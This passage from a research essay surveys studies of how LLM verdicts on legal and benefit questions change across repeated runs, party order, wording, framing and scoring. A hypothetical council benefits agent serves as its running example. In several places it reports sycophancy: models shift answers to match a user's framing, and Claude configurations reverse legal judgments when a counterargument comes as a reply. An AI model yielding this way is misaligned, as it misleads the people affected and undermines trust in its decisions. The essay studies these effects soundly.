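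Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked three models each question 20 times at temperature zero, with GPT-4o's seed also fixed. Because the answers were often long, they followed each one with a second request to name the winner. They scored stability as the share of the 20 answers that named the more frequent winner, so 14 answers for one party and six for the other would be 70 percent. If any answer differed from the rest, they called the model unstable on that question.

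| Model | Questions on which it was unstable | Answers that agreed with the court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The study also tested o1 on 50 of the questions. Its answers were unstable on 28 percent of them, plus or minus 12 points. It was probably more stable than GPT-4o, even though OpenAI had fixed o1's temperature at 1.

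A question counts toward the instability rate whether its 20 answers split 19 to 1 or 10 to 10, and many of GPT-4o's and Gemini's unstable questions had nearly unanimous answers. Twenty runs will also often miss rare changes. A model that names the other party once in 100 runs would give the same answer in all 20 runs about four times in five.

The more stable models were not clearly more accurate. GPT-4o was unstable on four times as many questions as Claude but matched the courts about as often. Gemini was the least stable and the least accurate, but three models are too few to show a trend. A better test would be whether each model was more accurate on the questions it answered consistently, but Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did not report this.

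The paper's claim that GPT-4o and Claude beat chance and that Gemini did worse than chance looks too strong. Its margin of error, about one percentage point, treats the 10,000 answers from each model as independent, but each model answered 500 questions 20 times, and answers to the same question mostly agree. A realistic margin is closer to four points, so none of the three models clearly differs from chance. Agreement with the court is also an odd measure of accuracy, since in every case a judge disagreed with the court.

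The three models were mostly unstable on different questions, which suggests that the difficulty of the cases wasn't the main cause, since hard cases should have affected all of them. All three were unstable on 24 questions, compared with about 12 if their instability had been independent, and the correlations between their stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18. A council whose agent split 60 to 40 on a claim therefore couldn't treat the split as good evidence that the law left the answer open.

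A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite results on the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. One question concerned a Colorado law that denied access to criminal records to people who wanted them for direct advertising. GPT-4o named the same winner in 60 percent of its runs, Claude in 55 percent and Gemini in 50 percent. All three applied the test of whether the restriction went further than necessary, and concluded that it didn't in the runs where they upheld the law and that it did in the others.

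This makes review harder. A court that read only one of the answers would see the correct legal test, a plausible application of it and a result that followed. It would see no sign that another run had applied the same test to the same facts and reached the opposite result.

### Newer models and other temperatures

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 are now obsolete. Repetition studies on newer models mostly use easier or quite different tasks, so they can show that variation persists but are a poor guide to how much answers would vary on a divided appeal.

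Ayyagari had four models compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, ten times each at temperature zero, with the model version held constant. On one set of prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 percent of its verdicts between runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5 to 10 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict every time on most items but changed about 40 percent of its verdicts on the few where it was inconsistent, for an overall rate of about 5 percent.

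The league tables that Ayyagari computed from Gemini's verdicts barely changed between runs, because the changes on single items largely cancelled out. Similarly, a council could truthfully report that its agent grants the same share of benefit claims every month, even though the outcome for some claimants depended on the run.

In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), six models each judged three times whether support dialogues complied with a written rule. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between runs was 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.74 for GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. Five of the six models reached at least 0.85. Different models disagreed with one another more than variation between runs could explain, so a claimant's chances may depend more on which model the council bought than on which run decides the claim. *Do LLMs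 Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) also found that consistency varied widely when eight models judged persuasive replies to online posts under three different seeds. GPT-5.5 gave the same judgment all three times on about 90 percent of items, and MiniMax-M2.5 did so on 58.5 percent.

Some recent systems return a probability with each decision, so it is possible to see the probabilities at which decisions change. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a test in which five such systems received the same 50 comparisons twice. Four made the same decision every time and the fifth did so 96 percent of the time, although the probabilities shifted by 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points on average. In a stability test reported in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the Jev model changed its verdict on about 3 percent of items over five passes. All of these items had an average probability between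 40 and 60 percent. The housing claim, at 60 percent, is at the edge of that range.

National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) summarises an experiment that ran each task 1,000 times on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, under settings chosen for consistency. The models were 97 to 100 percent consistent on multiple-choice questions of legal knowledge. When they applied law to new facts, they were 62 to 92 percent consistent on simpler tasks and 17 to 61 percent on complex ones. These figures can't be compared with Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's, because this experiment counted a run as consistent only if both its reasoning and its outcome matched.

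Raising the temperature makes repeated answers less consistent, as the formula for a two-way choice predicts, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked open models each multiple-choice question ten times at three temperatures, and counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine answers matched. As the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1, the share of general-knowledge questions answered consistently fell from 53 to 11 percent for Llama 3 8B, but only from 98 to 94 percent for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured whether models refuse harmful requests, which is closer to an official decision. The rate at which Llama 3.1 8B switched between refusing and complying rose from 5.1 percent at temperature 0 to 23.6 percent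 at temperature 1.

Pinhanez and colleagues also checked whether the consistent answers were right. On general knowledge, 81 percent of Llama 3 8B's consistent answers were correct at temperature 0.3, and 94 percent at temperature 1. An answer that stays the same despite a lot of randomness must have had a large lead over the alternatives, and on familiar facts a large lead tends to go with being right. On medical exam questions, BioMistral 7B, a model trained on medical text, answered 75 percent consistently at the low temperature, but only about a third of those consistent answers were correct. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports that some of the models' consistency on contract questions also came from repeating the same wrong answer.

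### The same outcome for different reasons

Counting outcomes would not show whether an agent's reasons are consistent, because the agent could refuse the housing claim in every run and give a different reason each time. It might write in one letter that eleven weeks was too long, and in another that the claimant had moved in with her mother. A court could find one reason lawful and the other contrary to the evidence.

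*The Stability Trap* (2026) found that when models checked whether texts followed instructions, more than 99 percent of their verdicts agreed across runs, but the evidence they cited often changed. When an instruction concerned length, a model might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another for the same text, so at least one count was wrong. Since the verdict stayed the same, the count probably did not decide it. The reasons varied less where a model could quote the text, so requiring the council's agent to quote the file might make the reasons in its letters more consistent.

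Comparing reasons is harder than counting outcomes, because two runs can make the same point in different words. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes keeping only the runs that reached the most common answer, breaking their reasoning into separate claims, and using another model to judge whether each claim implies or contradicts its counterpart in other runs. Methods that compare overall similarity take less compute but can miss contradictions, because "the absence was temporary" and "the absence was not temporary" look nearly alike.

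A model's legal output can vary from run to run even when the task involves no decision. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model listed the legal issues in the same 50 court judgments twice. It found 78 issues in one run and 83 in the other, and a tax-law expert could match only 63 between the two runs. The legal sources cited for the matched issues also differed in part. An agent that identifies different issues on different runs is unlikely to give the same reasons for its decisions.

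### Whether the written reasoning drove the answer

The text that an agent writes before it answers can affect the answer. When two runs at temperature zero start from the same file and reach different conclusions, they differ only in tiny rounding errors and the words already written, so most of the influence must pass through those words. But the first words to differ may have no legal content, just as "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both true of Feynman's birthplace. The written reasoning can therefore help cause a refusal without being a correct explanation of it.

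In some tasks the record does show why runs differed. The newsletter tairc, in *How Repeated Runs Expose Instability Hidden by a Single Demo*, describes a 2026 preprint in which six models carried out the same data analysis over 480 attempts. Some runs at temperature zero reached different conclusions about the same research question. The researchers traced the variation to choices such as which files to leave out, how to break ties and what to do about missing data. These choices are operative reasons in a fairly strict sense, because anyone can reverse one, redo the calculation and see whether the conclusion changes. They also look more like different criteria than noise, although the preprint covered only one dataset and one task.

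A benefits agent's reasoning is prose, so nobody can recalculate its decision in the same way. But with a log of the claimant's run, the council could restart the model from successive points in the reasoning and let it finish 100 times from each. Suppose the grant rate is 60 percent at the start, stays about the same after the summary of the facts, and falls to 10 percent after the sentence that calls eleven weeks a considerable period. The council could then replace that sentence with a paraphrase, to see whether the rate stays low, and with a sentence that calls the absence short, to see whether the rate recovers. If both happen, the council has evidence for the reason given in the letter.

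Unlike rerunning the whole file, this test examines the actual run that refused the claim. However, it can miss influences that the text never mentions. A foreign surname might make the model more likely to write the damaging sentence, and the test would then show the sentence's effect but not the surname's. To detect that, the council would have to change the surname and count how often the sentence appears. The council would also need access to the full reasoning and the ability to restart the model partway through a text.

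### What reruns leave open

The council can run the agent on one file enough times to measure the spread of outcomes as precisely as it likes, but it can't tell from the counts whether the agent applies one criterion noisily or uses different criteria in different runs. The written reasons help a little. If every grant cited a limit of thirteen weeks and every refusal a limit of ten, a mixture of criteria would be the better guess. In the Colorado example, however, the models named the same test whichever side won. They might have applied one criterion noisily or put a different value on privacy in different runs, and an expert who finds both answers sound can't tell which.

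Making the agent exactly reproducible doesn't settle whether it has a determinate decision criterion either. Deterministic inference would still be useful to a court, though *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes it altogether. An expert could use it to confirm that the agent produced the claimant's refusal and that nobody had altered it, and to find the sentence where the run turned toward refusal.

Suppose, though, that the council keeps the temperature at 1, adopts the routines that add in a fixed order, and sets the seed to 7. The claimant is now refused every time the same file is run. With the seed at 8, the claimant might be accepted every time, and over many seeds the grant rate would still be about 60 percent. The council could repeat its decision, but housing law gives it no reason to choose one seed over another.

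## Changing the wording, order or framing of a case

To find out whether the agent would have decided differently if the landlord's letter had come before the claimant's, an experimenter has to swap the letters and keep everything else the same, rather than just rerun the file. The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which an irrelevant change alters the outcome. For legal decisions, the most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which language models judged appeals before and after the parties changed places.

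### Swapping the parties

Suttle and Lillis used 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed. Five came from the US collection that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme assembled, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides. Three of them and several other models, in 20 configurations altogether, acted as judges. Each read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, then named the winner.

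The choice of advocate made a large difference. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time, depending on the judge. This is not a fault in itself, because a good judge should respond to good arguments, but the model judges were probably responding in part to features that lawyers don't value. Two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, and neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although the model judges consistently found it the least persuasive.

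Suttle and Lillis tested the effect of order by rerunning the trials in which GPT-4o had argued against GPT-5.1, with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order. They chose this pairing because it had the largest advocate effect. The winner changed in 11 to 58 percent of trials. Order should sway a judge less when one argument is clearly better, so evenly matched advocates might well produce more changes.

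| Judge | Winner changed after the swap | First-listed party won | Usual answer when asked without arguments | Cases out of 15 with a significant preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, large thinking budget | 18% | 44% | 97% | 13 / 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, small budget | 16% | 45% | 95% | 13 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, large budget | 11% | 51% | 92% | 12 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, small budget | 11% | 51% | 89% | 11 / 12 |
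| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 51% | 93% | 11 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 14% | 53% | 89% | 13 / 12 |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 24% | 57% | 88% | 8 / 8 |
| DeepSeek 3.1, chat | 16% | 53% | 92% | 10 / 8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 26% | 41% | 94% | 7 / 10 |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 20% | 45% | 88% | 12 / 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking | 22% | 41% | 89% | 12 / 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 23% | 41% | 90% | 14 / 11 |
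| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 27% | 50% | 85% | 8 / 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, no reasoning | 26% | 55% | 87% | 11 / 8 |
| GPT-5 nano, medium reasoning | 31% | 54% | 86% | 9 / 11 |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 51% | 72% | 8 / 6 |
| Magistral Small | 38% | 41% | 71% | 8 / 11 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 35% | 88% | 11 / 10 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 31% | 58% | 86% | 11 / 9 |
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | 28% | 56% | 83% | 11 / 11 |

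The last column comes from the main experiment, which used Gemini 3 Pro because Google had not yet withdrawn it. The first number is for advocates who saw only the facts and the legal question, and the second is for advocates who also saw a summary of the arguments from the real case. Each judge decided each version of a case about 40 times, with different arguments, so one party had to win about 27 times for the judge's preference to count as significant. By that standard, the council's agent would count as having no preference about the housing claim, because it granted the claim only 60 percent of the time.

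### Position bias and plain instability

A flip can come from a steady bias towards one position, or the swap can tip the judge towards either position unpredictably. Suttle and Lillis tested for steady bias by asking whether the first-listed party won significantly more or less than half the time. Their table shows seven such configurations, of which five favoured the second-listed party. (Their text counts eight, but the eighth is a Gemini model for which the table shows no bias.)

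This test misses some of the bias because it includes the pairs of trials where the swap made no difference. In those pairs the same party won from both positions, so each position got one win, and only the flips can show a bias. The published percentages fit 116 pairs of trials for most judges, which is enough to work out the direction of the flips. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the large thinking budget flipped in 21 pairs, and the second-listed party won both times in 18 of them. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in 500 attempts, so these flips look like a steady bias, although the published test found no significant bias. GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning flipped about as often, in 20 pairs, but 11 flips favoured the first-listed party and nine the second, which looks like instability.

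Some flips would have happened without the swap, because a judge can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. To estimate how many, Suttle and Lillis use how often each judge gave its usual answer when it saw no arguments. For Gemini 3.1 Pro with the large budget this was 92 percent, so two runs would disagree between 8 and 15 percent of the time, depending on whether the unusual answers came from a few cases or from all of them. The swap changed the winner in 11 percent of trials, so order may have had no effect on Gemini. Claude Sonnet's runs would disagree at most 6 percent of the time, far less than its flip rate of 18 percent. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was no more consistent than a judge that tossed a coin, which would flip in half of the trials. A cleaner comparison would rerun the same prompts, arguments included, in the original order.

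Most of the larger models also favoured one party in most cases, whichever advocate argued for it. This preference could reflect a view of the law or the order in which the parties were presented. In the main experiment, the first party was always the one that had won in court. When the advocates saw only the facts, Magistral Small had a significant preference in eight cases, always for the second party.

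### One insurance question in nine formats

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether ordinary speakers of English would understand an insurance policy to cover the events in 138 scenarios. In one, a contractor named John has insurance for his "landscaping" work and is sued after a girl is hurt on a trampoline he installed in her family's garden. Each scenario was put in nine formats. Some asked whether John was covered, "yes or no" or "no or yes". Others asked whether he was not covered, or whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that he was. The last two offered the answers as options A and B, in either order.

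The model gave the same judgment in all nine formats in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a scenario. GPT-4 was the most consistent, with at least eight matching judgments on 68 of the 138 scenarios. Purushothama and colleagues warn that someone who wants a particular outcome could keep rewording the question until a model gives it.

The result is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it looks, because some of the formats are confusing. Four of the nine formats, three of which involved disagreement or negation, produced 67 percent of the answers that went against a model's own majority. People also find it hard to say whether they disagree that somebody is not covered. Without those four formats, the judgments were still unanimous in only 33 percent of cases.

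Some models may not have interpreted the policy at all. A model that answered "yes" to every question and always picked option A would produce five judgments of "covered" and four of "not covered" for every scenario. The smallest instruction-trained Llama model split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios, and it answered "yes" every time to the plain question. Such a model's judgments vary because the format determines whether "yes" or "A" means "covered", rather than because its interpretation of the policy changes.

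Most of the models were small or had received little training beyond predicting text and following instructions, and even GPT-4 is now old. Purushothama and colleagues chose such models because judges and scholars had argued that the amount of text models are trained on makes them good guides to ordinary meaning. The study is a fair test of that argument, but it is weak evidence of how much a current model's answers would vary. It also compared the models with people who had answered each question in only one format, so it can't show how much people's answers would have changed with the format.

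### Separating wording, order and chance

An experiment that runs each version of a prompt only once can't separate the effect of the change from chance. Feng and colleagues avoided this by repeating every combination of wording and order. They divided the total disagreement into four components. The prompt component is the effect of the wording, averaged over both orders, and the order component is the effect of position, averaged over the wordings. The call component is the disagreement between repeated calls with the same input. The interaction component is the part of the order effect that depends on the wording. For example, listing the tenant first might help her under one wording and hurt her under another.

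A test of the noise correction used identical "wordings", so the true prompt component was zero. With two calls per input, the usual calculation gave Qwen a prompt component of 0.041, and the corrected one gave −0.005. The correction also reversed a comparison between two models. Qwen3.6 had seemed more sensitive to wording than Gemma 3, at 0.025 against 0.019, but the corrected figures were 0.005 and 0.018. Published flip rates from single runs may contain similar errors.

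The main source of variation differed between models. Repeated calls accounted for 76 percent of the disagreement in Qwen3.6 and 89 percent in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. In Gemma 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, order was the largest source. The Haiku result fits the trials by Suttle and Lillis, where nearly all of the model's flips favoured the second-listed party, although the two tasks were quite different.

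Feng and colleagues combined votes from Qwen in groups of four, two in each order. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 also raised the share of groups that tied two against two by about 20 percentage points. They show mathematically that a dependence on position can push such votes towards ties even when the judge favours the right answer.

### Framing the question

The council could ask its agent about the housing claim with either "Should we stop this tenant's benefit?" or "Should we continue this tenant's benefit?" An agent that tends to answer "no" would keep the payments going if asked the first question and end them if asked the second.

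Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that the models they tested other than GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so the phrasing influenced the decision even when the physical action was the same. The 490 people in the preregistered study showed no such tendency. The models also had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they more often preferred doing nothing to acting. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both patterns appeared across different models, prompting methods and types of dilemma.

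Omission bias could matter to the council because the result of doing nothing depends on whether the tenant already receives the benefit. If she makes a new claim, doing nothing leaves her unpaid, but if the council is reviewing an existing claim, it lets the payments continue. An agent with a strong omission bias might refuse the new claim but let the existing one run, even though her eleven-week absence is equally temporary in both cases.

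Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive even to whether the options were labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier studies had confused the models' moral views with effects of how the options were presented.

Newer models also react to how sure the person asking sounds. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal choices, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and tested both options of each choice so that a model's own taste would cancel out. The models agreed with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" 27 percentage points more often than with "Luna is the better choice, right?" All but three models showed this difference. Part of the gap may come from the meaning of "maybe", because a model can think, without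 contradiction, that Luna might be better and that Willow might be too. But the gap was still 21 points when the question was whether to "go with" Luna, where that reading is less natural.

Many newer models agreed less often with "right?" than with a neutral question. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. Both versions reveal what the user wants, so the models seem to have reacted to the form of the sentence rather than resisted pressure.

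The measured effect of "right?" also depends on which neutral question it is compared with. Claude Haiku 4.5 said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 24 percent of the time and to the "right?" version 4 percent of the time, a drop of about 20 points. When the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?", the drop was about 50 points, from 59 to 8 percent. The measured effect of a caseworker's "this one is a refusal, right?" on the council's agent will therefore depend on the neutral question chosen. A user's wishes may be a good reason to agree about a cat's name, but a caseworker's wishes are irrelevant to whether an absence was temporary.

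Suttle and Lillis found a framing effect in legal decisions too. They had each model decide a case without any arguments, then presented an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the large thinking budget changed its answer in 11 percent of trials when the argument came in a fresh prompt, and in 55 percent when it came as a reply to the model's earlier answer. All four Claude configurations changed their answers more often in the reply format, which Suttle and Lillis attribute to training that makes models too eager to please the user. GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning changed its answer less often in that format, in 11 percent of trials rather than 17.

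### Whether the scoring exaggerates the effect

Some researchers think that much of this sensitivity comes from how experimenters score the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models questions from six standard tests, using 12 prompt templates. One common scoring method counts the listed option with the highest probability as the model's answer and ignores what the model would actually write. Under that method, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25 to 90 percent, depending on the template. When another language model judged whether the written answers were right, the standard deviation of the accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point.

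This is a strong objection to claims that rewording a test makes a model much better or worse, but a stable average can hide changes on individual questions. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each test. For 73 percent of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong across the 12 templates. For the other 27 percent, whether the model was right depended on the template. On a set of very hard science questions, the share with no change was only 52 percent. All the models ran at temperature zero, so sampling can't explain the changes. Hua and colleagues regard these as high rates of agreement, which is reasonable for comparing models, but a high overall rate doesn't help a claimant whose case is one where the template changes the answer.

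The objection applies to some of the legal evidence more than to the rest. Purushothama and colleagues inferred the judgments from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", although they compared this method with a manual reading of the written answers and found the probabilities more robust. Suttle and Lillis had their judges write an opinion and name the winner, and discarded only 35 of about 24,000 trials because the answer was unclear, so scoring is unlikely to explain the flips they found.

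The best evidence of stability in a legal task comes from Ovcharov's *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which tested models on multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for appeal judges. Across five phrasings of 400 of the questions, GPT-5.6's accuracy varied by half a percentage point, Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 2 points and Amazon Nova Pro's by about 4. Replacing the option letters with numbers or Cyrillic letters also made almost no difference, in contrast to what Oh and Demberg found in moral dilemmas.

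How much this shows about single decisions depends on how accurate the model is. GPT-5.6 got about 96 percent of the questions right in every phrasing, so at most about 8 percent of its results can have changed between any two phrasings. Sonnet was right about 75 percent of the time, so about half of its results could have changed if it missed a completely different quarter of the questions under another phrasing. A change that large is very unlikely, but only a question-by-question comparison could rule out a smaller one. Unlike split appeals, exam questions also have an official right answer.

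### Whether the effects cluster in close cases

If a change of wording or order moves the agent's margin by a fixed amount, it should change the outcome only when the margin is small. Wording B causes the claimant to lose her grant at temperature zero, but it would not change the outcome for a tenant with a five-week absence, because it would only reduce her margin from 1.6 to 0.8.

Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, tested how the order of options affects models that pick one directly, without writing any text. Qwen3-8B sorted bank customers' questions and online posts into categories, and the researchers counted how many answers changed when they shuffled the list of categories. Shuffling changed about 5 percent of the answers with two categories and 17 to 19 percent with 20. For more than 90 percent of the changed answers with 20 categories, the answer before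 or after the shuffle was among the model's three top-ranked categories.

They also measured the model's certainty by asking about each category separately, so that order could not affect the measurement. Shuffling changed more than a third of the answers when the most probable category had less than 80 percent of the total probability, and 7 percent when it had at least 99.9 percent.

The flips cluster in close cases but also occur elsewhere. With 20 categories, 43 percent of the questions were in the most certain group. That group had a flip rate of 7 percent, so roughly one flip in six happened where the model had seemed almost sure. The lower rates are more relevant to a benefit decision, which has only two outcomes. But these were routine sorting tasks, and a model could easily be less certain about a legal question.

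The council couldn't find the risky files from how confident the agent seems in its ordinary answers. When Qwen3-8B saw the whole list at once, it gave its chosen category an average probability of between 93 and 99.5 percent, even on the questions where shuffling often changed the answer. Running each file in both orders would be a better check, and it would only double the number of runs.

Ovcharov's results suggest that the position of an answer option largely determines a model's choice when the model has little other information. He showed models the answer options without the question, so they had to guess which option looked like real law. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the last option 45 percent of the time and the first 8 percent. Moving the right answer from first to last raised its accuracy from 12 to 65 percent. GPT-5.6, which could often recognise the right option without the question,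 picked each of the four positions almost equally often.

However, a case that is close for the model may not be close in law. In one of the insurance scenarios, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured the answer that she was covered, but only 17 percent of the people asked agreed. So if a model's answer changes when two letters are swapped, or differs between repeated runs, that is poor evidence that the law allowed either outcome.

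### Whether averaging finds a criterion or makes one

One remedy is to run the agent on every order and average the results. Two parties can be listed in only two orders, so the average can't depend on which party comes first. Covering every order is impractical with longer lists, since ten options have more than 3.6 million orders. Huang and colleagues tested a method that uses only the orders obtained by repeatedly moving the first option to the end. With GPT-6 Luna, it halved the average flip rate over five tests, from 13.2 to 6.6 percent. They then removed Luna's flips completely with their own method, which scores each option separately and compares only the best few, in an order that doesn't depend on the original list.

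These methods don't always choose the same answer. On a test of 1,400 hard questions, Qwen3-8B got 53.1 percent right with the averaging method and 51.6 percent with the new one, so the two must have disagreed on at least 21 questions. The choice of what to average can also decide a case. Suppose the council tries three equally proper wordings, and the agent's probability of granting the claim is 99 percent under the first and 25 percent under each of the others. The average is just under 50 percent, so the claim fails. If the council instead averages the logarithms of the probabilities, as Huang and colleagues did, and rescales the result, the probability is 69 percent and the claim succeeds. The facts and the law don't favour either calculation. There is also no complete list of wordings to average over, so somebody has to decide which ones to include.

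Averaging can also produce a tie, as in the housing claim, where grant rates of 60 and 40 percent average to 50. Ties were common enough in Feng and colleagues' experiments that the rule for handling them affected the conclusions. Settling ties by a coin toss instead of leaving them undecided changed the measured effect of temperature on Qwen's accuracy by almost 10 percentage points. If a council always refused tied claims, the council rather than the model would be making the legal decision to place the burden of proof on the claimant.

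Whether averaging recovers a criterion the agent already had depends on how the irrelevant change affects different cases. If wording B lowers every claim's margin by the same amount, the agent ranks the claims identically under both wordings, and only the cutoff changes. In the invented case the cutoff is thirteen weeks under A and nine under B, so averaging the margins would put it at eleven. The length of the absence would still be the reason for a refusal, although the agent never used an eleven-week limit under either wording. But if the effect of the wording varies from claim to claim, the two wordings rank the claims differently, and averaging can create a new criterion by producing a ranking the agent has under neither wording. The council would have to compare the rankings over many files to tell which is happening, because the flip rate alone doesn't show it.

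A new criterion may still be a good one. The averaging step is part of the agent's set-up, and the council could adopt the combined procedure openly before it decides any claims. It would still need to check that the procedure responds to the relevant facts, since an agent that refused every claim would also have a flip rate of zero. The refusal letter would also be a problem, because the averaging step produces only a number, while each run produces its own letter. When the runs disagree, some letters explain why the absence was temporary and others why it wasn't. The council would have to pick a letter that matched the averaged outcome, whose reasons would come from one run under one wording.

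## Looking for stable priorities across many choices

When the council's agent picks household X over household Y for a vacant flat, the choice fits any ranking that puts X above Y. To find out whether the agent's choices follow one ranking, the council would need to see it choose between many households. Researchers have run such tests on language models and disagree about whether the models have stable priorities.

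### Fitting a ranking to many choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models on 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The researchers asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times per order at temperature 1, and pooled the answers for that pair into one percentage.

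They then gave each outcome an average score, μ, and a spread, σ, choosing the values that best reproduced the percentages under a random utility model:

P(X over Y) = Φ((μX − μY) / √(σX² + σY²))

Φ, the cumulative normal curve, gives 50 percent when the two averages are equal and 84 percent when they are one unit of combined spread apart. Suppose the council's agent picks household X over Y in 76 percent of runs, and Y over Z equally often. If all three households have the same spread, the averages in each pair are about 0.7 units apart. X and Z are then 1.4 units apart, so the agent should pick X over Z about 92 percent of the time. If it picks X over Z only half the time, no set of scores fits all three results.

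Comparing X with Z tests the scores only if the council leaves that comparison out when fitting them. With 500 outcomes, there are 124,750 possible pairs but only 1,000 numbers to adjust, a score and a spread for each outcome, so many choices remain to be predicted. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fitted scores predicted held-out choices better in larger models. They also drew random sets of three outcomes and checked for cycles like those Tversky found in students' choices between gambles. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models did so less than 1 percent of the time. In those models, the scores could also be predicted fairly well from the model's internal activity, which is some evidence that the ranking is more than a summary of the answers.

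This is good evidence of a ranking over very different outcomes, but most of the comparisons were probably easy. Two outcomes drawn at random from 500 are on average 167 places apart in any ranking. A model with only a rough sense of importance will rank a parrot below a child's life every time and will seldom produce a cycle. Two households with strong claims to the flat are more like outcomes that are close together in the ranking, where a small change can reverse the choice. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old now. The trend with size is a reason to expect more coherence from current models, but not a measurement of it.

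### How averaging over orders can create coherence

An agent that always picks the household listed first has no ranking. If the council asks it about X and Y, then Y and Z, then Z and X, it picks X, Y and Z in turn, which is a cycle. With each pair reversed, it produces the opposite cycle. But if the council averages the two orders, every household wins half of its comparisons against every other. Three equal scores fit these percentages perfectly, so the agent looks coherently indifferent, although its choices were cyclic in both orders.

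Mazeika and colleagues discuss this problem and argue that the averaging is justified. They interpret choosing the same letter in both orders as indifference, which a model can't express directly when it may answer only "A" or "B". For example, GPT-4o chose "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car, but it chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000 and the car in both when it was $1,000. Across many models, scores fitted to the averaged answers also predicted held-out choices much better than scores fitted without averaging.

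Averaging cancels position effects, which a utility model can't represent, so it should improve the fit whatever causes those effects. The better predictions therefore don't show that the models were expressing indifference. With the money listed first, GPT-4o switched from the car to the money somewhere between $1,000 and $3,000. With the car listed first, it switched somewhere between $3,000 and $10,000. This difference could be explained by a vague idea of what a car is worth to it, or by a fixed bonus for whichever option is listed first.

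Both descriptions have the same result for a claimant. If the agent is nearly indifferent between her household and another, the council's habit of listing the older application first may decide who gets the flat. The fitted ranking would then correctly show the two households as equal but omit the listing order, which was the only thing that decided between them.

### When the survey changes the values

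Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about models' values. They put 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, at temperature zero. They varied whether the list of answers began with "very important" or "not at all important", and whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. Their benchmark was the standard deviation between 15 countries' average human answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that.

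A second experiment tested decisions instead of opinions. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs with contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated 600 of these pairs. Khan and colleagues varied the number of points on the rating scale, the role in the prompt (hiring manager, job applicant or career coach), whether the model rated the letters together or separately, and whether it had to give reasons first. Having to give reasons first had a large effect on the choice between long-term and short-term outlooks (0.77 on their measure) and almost none on attitudes to hierarchy (0.015). A court might consider this change relevant, since it normally wants a decision-maker to think about the reasons before deciding. It would have more trouble accepting that a five-point scale and a six-point scale favour different applicants.

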